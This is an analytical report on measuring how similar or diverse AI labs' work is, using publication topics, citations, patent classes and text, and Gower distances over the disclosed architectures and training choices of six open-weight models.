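Klinger and colleagues also asked whether companies' research was narrower than everyone else's. They took random samples of 1,000 papers with at least one company author and 1,000 with none, all from after 2015, and repeated this 30 times for each index and setting. The company papers were less diverse on all nine measures. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems and advertising, and on the hardware that deep learning runs on. Other institutions did relatively more work on medical scans, pandemics, law and ethics.

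This result is about companies as a group, and the 15 most active included Bosch and Siemens, which are not frontier labs. It also doesn't separate diversity within companies from diversity between them, so the pooled sample could lack variety because each company's research is narrow or because the companies' research is similar.

To look at individual organisations, the researchers ran a regression on 188 of them, each with at least 75 AI papers, over the three years from 2018 to 2020:

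diversity = α + β₁ × company + β₂ × log(number of papers) + β₃ × year + error

Here "company" is 1 for a company and 0 for any other organisation, so a negative β₁ means companies are less diverse than other organisations with a similar number of papers. The researchers estimated β₁ for all nine measures, with and without a separate constant for each organisation, and 15 of the 18 estimates are negative.

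The published table needs careful reading. All 18 estimates carry at least one star, and according to the table's key a single star means p < 0.1. But the table also gives t-values, which are the estimates divided by their standard errors. With this much data, a t-value has to be at least about 1.65 in size to earn one star, and 1.96 to meet the usual 5% threshold. Half of the starred estimates have t-values smaller than 1. The stars are evidently wrong, so readers should go by the t-values:

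| t-value for company status | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | −0.99 | −1.79 | −1.67 |
| Balance, with organisation constants | −0.80 | −1.33 | −2.25 |
| Weitzman | 0.69 | −0.15 | −4.41 |
| Weitzman, with organisation constants | 0.89 | 0.43 | −2.84 |
| Rao-Stirling | −1.28 | −0.32 | −3.66 |
| Rao-Stirling, with organisation constants | −0.69 | −0.28 | −2.22 |

Only five of the 18 t-values reach 1.96 in absolute value, and all five are negative and come from the third setting. Three of them are from the versions with organisation constants, which are hard to interpret. Google is a company in all three years, so its constant already includes the effect of being a company, and the regression can't separate the two without a further assumption. Without those versions, two of the nine remaining results are clear. By contrast, the number of papers has a t-value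 above 6 in every version.

The constants for single organisations suggest that the distinction between companies and universities may not be the important one. The narrowest organisations included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. The margins of error are very wide, as Klinger and colleagues warn.

Houssard's more recent data give the general finding some support. Houssard took papers in computer vision, language processing, classifiers and expert systems from Papers with Code, a site that linked papers to their software. Each paper had exactly three topics from a standard list. To correct for group size, Houssard drew random samples as large as the smallest group 1,000 times and averaged the entropy. Academic papers had more diverse topics in all four areas.

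Houssard also measured how unusual each paper's combination of topics was. The method links every paper to its topics and then shuffles the links many times, which shows how often two topics would meet by chance. The score for a pair is

z = (observed count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation after shuffling

If two topics occur together in 30 papers, and the shuffled versions average 20 with a standard deviation of 4, then z is 2.5 and the pair is conventional. A negative score marks an unusual pair. Papers with at least one industrial author tended towards conventional pairs, and mixed teams looked much like purely industrial ones. Houssard suggests that bringing in an industrial author pulls a project towards industry's interests. Companies may also seek out academics who already share those interests, and the data are consistent with both explanations.

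### Citations and co-authorship

Companies might narrow the field indirectly if other researchers follow their lead. Klinger and colleagues found that papers involving a company had an average of 26.5 citations, compared with 13.6 for other papers. Some of this gap could be because companies work on popular subjects, but company papers still received about 2.1 times as many citations after Klinger and colleagues allowed for topic, year and the number of institutions.

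Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications*, likewise found that papers with a company author were cited significantly more. They note that Hartmann and Henkel found no such advantage in conference papers from 2004 to 2016, and suggest that citation patterns may have changed since. But both studies that found an advantage grouped purely industrial papers with joint papers. When Houssard separated them, joint papers did best, followed by purely academic papers and then purely industrial ones. The advantage may therefore come more from collaboration than from company involvement itself.

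Citations are only a rough guide to influence over methods, because researchers cite techniques they have rejected, and a lab that copies a competitor's unpublished technique has nothing to cite. When papers start using a term may be more informative. Hagendorff and Meding, whose work Färber and Tampakis review, searched about 10,000 conference papers for fashionable terms such as "adversarial" and "reinforcement" and found that academic papers lagged roughly two years behind company papers in using them.

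Co-authorship is a more direct channel. In Klinger and colleagues' data, 60% of company papers also had an author from a university or other educational institution. The universities that worked most with companies were elite American institutions with fairly narrow research profiles. The researchers speculate that these partnerships help spread deep learning, but did not test this.

More recent figures differ on whether such partnerships are becoming more common. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that the share of joint papers at AAAI and IJCAI rose from 2018, peaked around 2020 or 2021, and had fallen by 2023. Maganur and Kejriwal's adjusted figures for arXiv imply that this share barely changed from 2021 to 2025, as joint papers grew about 3.7-fold and all papers 3.6-fold.

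Maganur and Kejriwal also compared the share of joint papers with what random mixing would produce. If a fraction *a* of all authors are academics and the rest work in industry, a randomly assembled team of *k* people includes both with probability

1 − aᵏ − (1 − a)ᵏ

If researchers chose coauthors at random in a field that is 80% academics, 67% of five-person teams would include people from both universities and industry. The researchers divided the observed share of joint papers by this expected share, and the ratio was well below 1 in every major subfield. They take this as a sign of a divide between industry and universities. But random mixing is a demanding standard. People mostly write papers with colleagues who work near them, so even two universities on the same street would probably score below 1.

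### Why topics are a poor stand-in for methods

Two papers on the same topic can have almost no methods in common, and papers on different topics can share a method. As Zhou and colleagues point out, researchers use transformers in both computer vision and language processing, so a field can cover many topics with a single architecture. Klinger and colleagues found that topics associated with the "neural and evolutionary computing" category became less prominent during the deep learning boom, possibly because people working on neural networks were filing their papers under vision or language.

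Labeling conventions also differ between research communities. According to Khanbayov and Kurban, authors at ACL, a language-processing conference, tend to label papers by task, while those at ICML, a machine learning conference, tend to label them by method. A keyword count that covers both conferences will therefore mix tasks with methods.

In Houssard's study, industrial papers covered fewer topics than academic ones, but the code that came with them was more varied in its programming languages. Python made up about 43% of language use in academic projects and 37% in industrial ones, and the Gini coefficient for inequality between languages was 0.77 in academic projects and 0.64 in industrial ones. Programming languages are very different from training methods, but this result is a good reason not to infer one kind of diversity from another.

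A more promising approach is to extract methods directly. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) describes using a language model to profile more than 100,000 papers from over 20 conferences. Besides topics, the profiles cover datasets, computing power, model size and what each institution specialises in. These details are much closer than topics are to the choices labs make when they build a model, but they can only be extracted from papers that report them.

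### What frontier labs still publish

Several sources from 2025 and 2026 suggest that American frontier labs publish less than they used to, or publish in places that bibliometric databases don't cover. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports some evidence that public AI research declined generally between 2023 and 2024, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. The paper cites reporting that the lab may be holding research back for competitive reasons. In June 2026, The Information described frontier companies as cutting back on published research.

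*超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a preprint by John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, and colleagues. They examined papers published by 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth over a billion dollars. They counted only the 2,077 papers whose first or corresponding author worked at one of the companies. More than half of the companies had no such papers. OpenAI accounted for nearly 40% of all the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more of these papers. The study leaves out Google, Microsoft and Meta, which are publicly traded, and doesn't count blog posts or technical reports.

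That last omission is serious for frontier labs. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's public statements from 2015 to 2025, drew on 424 web articles and only 180 research publications. A bibliometric database would miss most of that material. Researchers also couldn't draw samples of 1,000 papers from a lab with 180. They would have to use much smaller samples, in which chance would determine whether a rare topic appeared.

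Counting blog posts would help, but the labs would still be choosing what to reveal. According to the *research and development* chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as the size of the training data for several of their largest systems. This selection can make labs look more different or more alike than they are. If two labs trained their models in the same way, but one published only its safety research and the other only its work on efficient hardware, their papers would have no topics in common and the labs would look completely different. Two labs that trained their models in quite different ways would look the same if both published only safety research.

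The bias also varies by country. According to a *Science* report reposted by Roughly Daily, Ioannidis and colleagues found that Chinese firms consistently published more papers than American ones. An index built from papers could therefore show a growing Chinese share of the field's methods only because American labs had stopped describing theirs.

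## Measuring overlap in patents

Patents are another large public record of what companies work on. To patent an invention, a company has to describe it in writing, so patents could reveal work that a lab would never put in a paper. Economists have used them since the 1980s to measure how similar firms' technologies are. The method can compare Google with Microsoft, but Anthropic has few patents and DeepSeek seems to have none.

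### Comparing patent classes

Patent examiners sort inventions into technical classes, mainly so that they can find earlier patents on similar things. In 1986 the economist Adam Jaffe used these classes to compare firms. He worked out what share of each firm's patents fell into each class, then took the cosine similarity of the two lists of shares, the same formula that researchers use for embeddings:

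similarity = Σ aₖbₖ / (√Σ aₖ² × √Σ bₖ²)

Suppose lab A has 60% of its patents in machine learning, 30% in language processing and 10% in chips, while lab B has 50%, 20% and 30%. Their similarity is

(0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3) / (√0.46 × √0.38) = 0.39 / 0.418 ≈ 0.93

Two firms score 1 if they divide their patents among classes in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no classes in common. The score doesn't depend on how many patents each firm has, so a lab with ten patents can score 1 against a lab with ten thousand.

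Scores are comparable only if they are calculated from the same set of classes. The two invented labs score 0.93 across three classes. Merging machine learning with language processing would raise their score to 0.96, and merging all three classes would make it 1. A score of 0.93 would be very high in most studies. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, compared American firms across 426 classes. The average pair scored 0.038, and IBM and Intel scored 0.76.

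Firms can also sell similar products without using similar technology. Bloom and colleagues give the example of Gillette, which owned the battery maker Duracell, and Valence Technologies, which made batteries with a new phosphate chemistry. The two firms' products scored 0.33 for similarity, far above the average, but their patents scored only 0.01. Two labs that both sell chatbots could likewise use different technology.

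### Giving credit for related classes

Jaffe's formula treats any two classes as completely different. A firm with all its patents in machine learning would score 0 against one with all its patents in language processing, even though the two fields share many techniques. Bloom and colleagues corrected for this by first measuring how related the classes are. They listed every firm's share of patents in each class and took the cosine of each pair of lists. The result, ωₖₗ, is close to 1 if the same firms concentrate on both classes and 0 if no firm patents in both. The similarity of two firms then becomes

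Σₖ Σₗ ωₖₗ aₖbₗ / (√Σ aₖ² × √Σ bₖ²)

If machine learning and chips have a relatedness of 0.5 in the example, and the other pairs have none, the top of the fraction grows by 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.115, and the score rises from 0.93 to 1.21. This version is useful for ranking pairs of firms, but because it can exceed 1, it has no fixed value that means "identical".

The relatedness scores also depend on who owns the patents, not on how the inventions work. If a few large companies patent both chips and chatbots, the two patent classes will look related. Klinger and colleagues' distances between research topics have a similar weakness.

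### Comparing the text of patents

Patent classes are often too broad to show what an invention does, so some researchers compare the patents' words instead. Arts, Cassiman and Gomez, in *Text matching to measure patent similarity*, divided the number of keywords that two patents share by the number of distinct keywords across both. Two patents with 37 keywords each, 14 of them shared, would score 14/60, or about 0.23. Thirteen technical experts rated the similarity of pairs of patents, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the text scores. That is impressive, but a high correlation was easier to get because the researchers deliberately chose pairs from across the whole range of scores. The method missed some similar inventions because their patents used different words, such as "monitoring errors" and "defect inspection".

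Arts, Cassiman and Hou (2021), in *Technology Differentiation and Firm Performance*, extended the approach to whole portfolios. They gave each keyword a weight for each firm:

weight = share of the firm's patents with the word × log₁₀(all firms / firms that use the word)

They then took the cosine of the firms' lists of weights. The results correlated at only 0.38 with a similar measure based on classes, so the choice between text and classes matters a lot. Google and Yahoo scored 0.931 in 2009, one of the highest scores for any pair of American public companies between 1980 and 2015.

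This weighting could cause trouble in a study of AI labs because it gives no weight to words that every firm uses. A word that appears in 40% of a lab's patents has a weight of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 if one firm in a hundred uses it, but 0 if every firm does. "Transformer" might therefore have a high weight in a comparison of all American companies, but it would have none in a study limited to labs that all use the word.

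Embeddings can match patents that use different words for the same thing. *A Text-Embedding-based Approach to Measure Patent-to-Patent Technological Similarity* (2020) describes its method as less sensitive to jargon than keyword matching. *NoLBERT* (2025) trained a language model to tell whether two pieces of text came from the same patent, then averaged the embeddings of each firm's patents to compare firms. Averaging hides how varied a firm's patents are, so a lab with one patent on chips and another on chatbots could end up with the same average as a lab with two patents on chips for chatbots.

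### What AI developers patent

The first column of figures below comes from *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. That column counts patent families in generative AI. A family groups the filings for one invention in different countries. The other two columns cover AI as a whole. Their figures come from *Inventing AI* (2026), by the patent data company IFI CLAIMS, except for Alibaba's figure, which comes from the press release *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone*. A dash means that these sources give no comparable figure.

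| Developer | Generative AI families published, 2014–2025 | AI applications in 2025, worldwide | AI applications in 2025, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 2,702 | – | – |
| Baidu | 1,902 | – | – |
| Google | 1,083 | 1,672 | 671 |
| Microsoft | 865 | – | 585 |
| Alibaba | 805 | – | 4 |
| ByteDance | 789 | – | – |
| Huawei | 472 | 1,822 | – |
| Meta | 349 at most | – | – |
| OpenAI | – | 35 | 27 |
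| Anthropic | – | 8 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | – | None found | None found |

Meta's figure is an upper limit, because Meta is not in WIPO's top 25 and the last company on that list had 349 patent families. SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications and investment company, has the most, with 2,985, so patent counts are a poor guide to who is at the frontier.

Alibaba is close to Microsoft in the first column but below Anthropic in the last. According to WIPO, Chinese applicants file most of their patents only in China, so a study of US patents would miss much of their work. Even so, 4 is suspiciously low for a company that filed 2,242 US applications of all kinds between 2019 and 2023. Some of its AI applications may be in the names of subsidiaries.

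The figures for OpenAI also disagree. IFI CLAIMS counts 35 applications in 2025, while WIPO gives 35 as the total that OpenAI held in late 2025. *OpenAI Patents*, a page by the patent data company GreyB, lists 140 patents, 46 of them granted. Part of the difference may come from the unit counted, because one invention filed in the US, France and Japan is one patent family but three applications.

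*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) applied a version of Jaffe's method to some of these companies, using US applications from 2019 to 2023. To locate language models among the patent classes, the study pooled natural-language patents citing the paper that introduced the transformer, and treated the pool as the portfolio of an imaginary firm. The cosine similarity between each company's portfolio and this pool was 0.75 for Google, 0.73 for Microsoft, 0.60 for Alibaba, 0.58 for Meta and 0.57 for Tencent.

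These scores mostly reflect the companies' wider businesses. Meta, whose Llama models are among the most widely used open models, scored well below the business software company Salesforce, at 0.75. Only 27 of Meta's 2,834 applications were about generating language. The scores also don't show how close the companies are to one another. Google and Microsoft are both fairly close to the pool, but their scores alone would allow a cosine between them as low as 0.10.

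### Too few patents, in classes that are too broad

When portfolios are small, chance has a large effect on measured similarity and can make similar labs look different. Suppose two labs both divide their inventions evenly between two classes, so their true similarity is 1. If each has only two patents, one lab may happen to have both in the first class and the other both in the second, for a score of 0. The average score over all the possibilities is 0.73.

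*Close to You?* (Benner and Waldfogel, 2007) measured this effect with patents from Kodak and Canon. With all the patents included, the straight-line distance between the firms' class shares was 0.329. When 25 class listings were drawn at random from each firm, 500 times, the distance averaged 0.403, and 90% of the results fell between 0.265 and 0.560. Patents in the data averaged 3.9 classes each. At that rate, Anthropic's eight applications from 2025 would provide about 31 listings. The uncertainty would probably be greater than in the Kodak test, because classes on the same patent tend to go together and so are not independent draws.

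Benner and Waldfogel suggest using every class listed on a patent, combining several years, or grouping classes into broader categories. Using every class has no drawback. Combining years is harder to justify for AI, where a lab's methods can change greatly in five years. Broader categories would make it harder to tell methods apart, which is already difficult with the existing classes. IFI CLAIMS found that one class, "computing arrangements based on biological models", is by far the main one for most of the top AI applicants. It covers neural networks in general, so a transformer and a design meant to replace it could both belong there. Finer subdivisions exist, but spreading a few dozen patents across them would leave very few in each.

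The class data suggest some differences. According to IFI CLAIMS, OpenAI's patents are mostly about language, Anthropic's cover the analysis of words and, more recently, image recognition, and Alibaba's and Baidu's concentrate on information retrieval and neural networks. But Anthropic has so few applications that one or two could account for its apparent interest in images.

### Delay, defence and secrecy

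Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after the company files it. SoftBank filed nearly all of its generative AI patents in 2023, but they appeared in 2025, so it would have had only seven in a ranking made at the end of 2023. IFI CLAIMS describes its figures as filings from 2025 but released them in July 2026, when most applications from the second half of 2025 should still have been unpublished. Either the figures are incomplete or they count applications published in 2025, many of which would describe work from 2023 or 2024.

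The delay before publication may also differ between labs. *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024), a post on the patent law blog IPKat, reported that OpenAI was seeking unusually fast approval. Since patent offices publish patents when they grant them, OpenAI's patents could appear sooner than a competitor's filed in the same month.

Companies don't choose what to patent at random either. OpenAI has pledged to use its patents only defensively, which usually means holding them in case a competitor sues. A company with that aim has reason to file in areas where it expects lawsuits, which may have little to do with its most important methods. A firm may also patent a larger fraction of what it knows when rivals spend more on research, according to a model by Bloom and colleagues. Two labs could then seem to converge on a subject because both had started patenting work they were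 already doing.

Trade secrets are probably the biggest obstacle to measuring overlap through patents. Labs train models on their own computers, where it would be hard to catch a competitor using a patented method, and the patent itself would explain the method to everyone, so secrecy is often the better protection. *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026), an article by the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes trade secrets as often the most natural fit for training data. Secrecy is less useful for product features, which competitors can see anyway.

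OpenAI's portfolio fits this explanation. WIPO describes it as covering specific products, such as image generation and text editing, rather than the underlying model designs. PatentVest, a patent analysis company, found no OpenAI patents on architecture, pretraining recipes or alignment methods, but did find one on an automatic 50% discount for reusing earlier input. Lily Iacurci of IFI CLAIMS, quoted in Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026), said some AI companies have only a few defensive patents while others rely more on trade secrets.

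Jaffe's formula divides zero by zero for a lab with no patents, so researchers generally have to leave such firms out, as Bloom and colleagues did. A patent index of frontier labs would therefore omit DeepSeek and xAI, for which IFI CLAIMS found no patents, even if their methods were unusual.

### What patents can still show

Patents are more useful for hardware. IBM and Intel scored 0.76 for overlap in patents but only 0.01 for overlap in products, partly because IBM's sales didn't include the chips it made for its own computers. A developer that designs chips only for its own data centres could likewise overlap with a chipmaker in patents but not in products. Patents can also show where large companies are developing similar products. In 2025, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft filed 225, 222 and 217 patent applications on AI agents worldwide. This is good evidence that all three are interested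 in agents, but it doesn't show that they train them in similar ways.

For the smaller portfolios, reading the patents makes more sense than calculating cosine similarity. Anthropic has applied for a patent on training agents to automate tasks, and OpenAI for one on a system that answers using a chain of reasoning steps. A filing is decent evidence that a lab has worked on something, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that it hasn't. Researchers can also search labs' papers for work related to a patent. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (Rose, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) presents an embedding model that handles both kinds of document and was the best of eight models at predicting which papers a patent would cite. Researchers could use it to check whether one lab is patenting the same work that another is publishing, even when the two labs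 seem to have nothing in common.

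## Comparing disclosed architectures and training choices

Open-weight models give much more direct evidence than patents, because developers release architectural details with the weights. An analyst can list those design choices in a table and score two models by the share of choices on which they differ. Describing the choices is harder than calculating the score, because a small change in wording can make the same models look like clearly different designs instead of near copies.

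### Where the details come from

Developers use a technical report to describe how they built and tested a model, and summarise the report in a model card included with the download. The download also includes a configuration file listing the settings that software needs to load the model, such as the number of layers. In *My Workflow for Understanding LLM Architectures*, Raschka (2026) recommends starting with the technical report, but warns that reports from industry labs are often less detailed than they used to be.

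A model's configuration file is usually a better source on its architecture than the developer's written description, because the model would fail to load if the file gave the wrong number of layers. The file normally contains nothing about the optimiser, the data or post-training, so outsiders depend on what the developer chose to write about them.

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, has already compiled much of the data needed to compare architectures. His *LLM Architecture Gallery* gives each model a card with its size, release date, attention type and mix of layers. He explains in *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* that the cards mark missing data as "N/A" instead of using an estimate from an unrelated source. The cards also leave out many training details.

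### The features

In attention, the model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called a query and compares it with stored lists, called keys, for the earlier tokens. The store grows with the length of the text, and most variants of attention shrink it. Grouped-query attention lets several attention heads, the parallel units that make the comparisons, share one set of stored lists. Latent attention stores a compressed version. Sliding-window layers compare each token only with those within a fixed distance before it, such as 512 tokens. Linear attention layers, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi Delta Attention, keep a running summary of constant size.

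Feed-forward layers sit between the attention layers and process each token separately. A dense layer uses all its weights for every token, while a mixture-of-experts layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token.

Position encoding represents the order of the tokens. The usual method, rotary encoding, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Some models add a learned adjustment instead, and some have no explicit encoding. Normalisation rescales numbers inside the network to stop them growing too large.

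The optimiser is the rule that turns prediction errors into changes to the weights. AdamW, long the standard choice, scales the step for each weight separately, whereas the newer Muon computes the step for a whole matrix of weights together. The table should also include rows for data sources and post-training steps.

### Rules for filling in the table

Every table entry needs a date and an exact model version. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it did not disclose the number of active parameters (the weights used for any one token). The model card published with the weights later that month gave the number as 104 billion. An analyst who filled in the table at the announcement would have marked the number as unknown, and that entry would have been out of date by the end of the month.

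Sources for the same model can also conflict. The developer of Ling 3.1 Flash reports that the model can handle a million tokens of text, but the model's configuration file sets a limit of 262,144. Either figure is defensible if the analyst uses the same kind of source for every model.

Developers can use different names for the same operation. Kimi K3 applies "L2" normalisation to queries and keys in most of its layers, and Meta's Muse Spark Open uses "scaleless QK-Norm". L2 normalisation divides a vector by its length. The usual form of QK-Norm divides it by the root mean square of its entries, which is the length divided by the square root of the number of entries. Without a learned scale, the two results differ only by a constant factor, so they should count as one method in the table.

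An empty cell can mean three things, and the table should distinguish them. The model may lack the feature, as Kimi K3 lacks position encoding in its attention layers. The question may not apply, such as how many experts a dense model has. Or the answer may be unknown. For example, if a model card doesn't mention normalisation, that is no evidence that the model lacks it.

Even careful analysts make mistakes, so it helps to have two people fill in the table separately and compare their entries. For example, *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) records a correction to the position of the normalisation layers in a diagram of OLMo 2, an open model.

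### Simple matching and Gower distance

Simple matching works when every feature is a category:

distance = number of features that differ / number of features compared

Two models that differ on one feature out of four have a distance of 0.25. The statistician John Gower published a more general version in 1971, which also handles numbers, weights and missing values:

d = Σ wₖdₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of feature k, and dₖ is the difference between the two models on that feature. For a categorical feature, dₖ is 0 if the models match and 1 if they don't. For a numerical feature, dₖ is the gap between the two models' values divided by that feature's range in the table. Both sums leave out any feature that is unknown for either model. With equal weights, no numerical features and no missing values, Gower distance is the same as simple matching.

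### Six models compared

The table below covers six open-weight models from different developers, released between April and October 2026. Gemma 4 31B is much smaller than the others, but it comes from Google, which keeps its most capable models closed. The entries come from Raschka's cards and, for the two Chinese models, from DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). Details of Kimi K3's post-training come from notes on Moonshot's technical report in *Kimi K3* by Diogenes / Oratis. A question mark means that these sources don't give the detail, although the developer may have published it elsewhere.

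| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Muse Spark Open (Meta) | Beam (Reflection AI) | Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab) | Gemma 4 31B (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Compressed | Kimi Delta and latent | Gated grouped-query, sliding windows | Gated grouped-query, sliding windows | Grouped-query, sliding windows | Grouped-query, sliding windows |
| Feed-forward layers | Experts | Experts | Experts | Experts | Experts | Dense |
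| Position encoding | Rotary | None | Rotary in windowed layers only | Rotary in windowed layers only | Learned | Rotary |
| Normalised queries and keys | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Optimiser | Muon | Muon | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Data sources | Broad categories | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Post-training | Specialists, then distillation | Specialists, then distillation | ? | ? | ? | ? |

"Gated" attention has an extra control that can turn down the output of each attention layer. DeepSeek's entry for data is too vague for comparison, because almost any lab could truthfully list the same kinds of data. Its report gives a total of more than 32 trillion tokens, including web pages, code, mathematics and long documents, but no proportions.

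The first four rows are complete, so simple matching can compare all 15 pairs on architecture. A coarse version of the table records only whether each model has attention layers, tracks word order and normalises its numbers. All six do, so they differ only in whether they use dense layers or experts. The fine version uses the entries as they stand.

In the next table, distances from the coarse version are below the diagonal, and those from the fine version are above it.

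| | DeepSeek | Kimi | Muse | Beam | Inkling | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kimi | 0 | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Muse | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Beam | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Inkling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.50 |
| Gemma | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |

The average distance between two labs is 0.08 in the coarse version, which suggests that the labs build nearly the same thing. In the fine version it is 0.52, meaning that a typical pair differs on about half of its design choices.

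In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka remarks on how structurally similar DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 still are to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and asks whether developers have mostly been refining the same foundations. But even a coarse classification, such as whether a model is a transformer, can require judgement. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 12 attention layers and 48 layers of Mamba-2, an alternative to attention that keeps a running summary of the text. It is a transformer if the definition requires only some attention layers, but not if they must outnumber the alternatives.

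The fine version also misses some differences. Muse Spark Open and Beam have a distance of 0, and they share some details that aren't in the table, such as picking 8 of 256 experts for each token. But Muse has about three windowed layers for every layer that attends to the whole text, while Beam has nearly five, and Muse also compresses the data going into its experts. Adding a row for either feature would separate them.

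### The same effect across 138 models

The choice of categories matters just as much for a whole collection of models. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts the attention mechanisms on 138 cards. Only one model, xLSTM 7B, has no attention. Of the rest, 96 use grouped-query attention or a close relative, 36 use latent attention, 4 use the original multi-head attention, and 1 uses an unusual design.

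These counts can go into the Herfindahl version of the effective number:

| Categories | Effective number |
|---|---|
| Any attention, or none | 1.01 |
| Main type of attention | 1.81 |
| Main type of attention, plus any sliding-window, linear or Mamba-style layers | 5.2 |

The last row divides the models into 11 groups. The largest contains 40 models that combine grouped-query attention with sliding windows. Raschka cautions that the figures count cards, not separate model families. Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 Code have the same text architecture but count three times, and Fireworks made Ember-1 by training Kimi K3 further. An analyst interested in labs' design decisions should count each inherited architecture once.

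### Weights and unknown features

Of the six models, only DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 have entries for training. Their attention layers have little in common, but their training looks similar in outline. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to match the specialists' predictions on text that the single model had generated. Moonshot did much the same with nine specialists.

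Including the optimiser and post-training reduces the distance between these two models from 0.50 to 2/6 = 0.33. The other distances don't change, because Gower's formula skips unknown features. The two labs look more alike partly because more is known about them, so an analyst should publish each distance with the number of features compared.

Treating "unknown" as a category of its own would be worse. Muse and Gemma would then match on optimiser and post-training, and their distance would fall from 0.75 to 0.50, only because neither model has those entries filled in. The distance between DeepSeek and Gemma would rise from 0.50 to 0.67 because Gemma's missing entries would count as differences. It is safer to calculate the lowest and highest distances that the missing entries would allow.

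Weighting all rows equally is also a choice, and it counts architecture twice as much as training because four rows describe architecture and only two usable rows describe training. Giving each group half the weight puts DeepSeek and Kimi at 0.25. Someone worried mainly about flaws in attention could use only the architecture rows and triple the weight of the attention row, which would put the same two models at 4/6 = 0.67.

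Some rows also depend on one another. *Kimi K2* (Bai, Zhao et al., 2025) describes adding a clipping step to Muon to keep training stable. DeepSeek left this step out because its architecture allowed it to normalise queries and keys directly, which prevents the same problem. If a table has separate rows for clipping and normalisation, a single decision about stability could count as two differences. Analysts can reduce this double counting by grouping related rows and giving each group a fixed total weight.

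The training rows can also be compared coarsely or finely. Moonshot used a variant of Muon that updates each attention head separately, so at a finer level the optimisers differ and the distance over six rows rises to 0.50. In September 2026, however, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported that DeepSeek had also adopted a head-by-head version, and cited Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5 as further evidence that it works better. Comparing models from different months can therefore make a difference in timing look like a difference in method.

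### Features that are numbers

A single unusual model can distort Gower distance for numerical features, because the measure divides each difference by the feature's range. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 3.1% of its parameters for each token, Muse Spark Open uses 5.1%, and Gemma, which is dense, uses 100%. With Gemma in the table, the range is 96.9 percentage points, so the distance between DeepSeek and Muse is 2/96.9 = 0.02. Without Gemma, DeepSeek and Muse are the two extremes, and the distance between them is 1.

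Taking logarithms first would make the distance 0.14 with Gemma in the table, which better reflects that one figure is about 1.6 times the other. Dropping Gemma would still change the distance, though. To prevent that, the analyst has to fix the range in advance instead of taking it from the models in the table.

A numerical feature can also show convergence that categories miss. In Kimi K3, 24 of 93 layers attend to the whole text, compared with 16 of 62 in Muse Spark Open. Both shares are about 26%, although the remaining layers use linear attention in one model and sliding windows in the other. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports a median share of one quarter among seven designs from that year, with the spread narrowing slightly, from 0.067 to 0.062, when Kimi K3 was added. Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but the result suggests that labs may be settling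 on the same proportion of full-attention layers while using different mechanisms for the rest.

### Whether small differences protect against shared failure

Many of these differences are ways of saving money. For a text of a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, and 10% of the memory for stored keys and values. Its developers wanted attention to use less computation and memory, and had no particular reason to make the model's mistakes differ from those of other models. If two labs train on similar text and reward similar answers, their models could easily learn the same false beliefs even if they use different kinds of attention.

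Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how little a difference in the table can mean. Moonshot made it by training Kimi K3 further and converting its 24 latent attention layers to DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens instead of using every earlier token. Much of what K3 had learned, including its errors, probably survived the conversion. Yet in the fine version of the table, K3 and K3.1 Pro would be 0.25 apart, while Muse and Beam, which come from different companies, are 0 apart.

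Models with the same architecture can also differ in training. Soofi S, a German-English model, has the same architecture as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, but its developers trained it from scratch on 26.68 trillion tokens that they chose themselves. The architectural distance between the two models is 0, though they may have learned quite different things.

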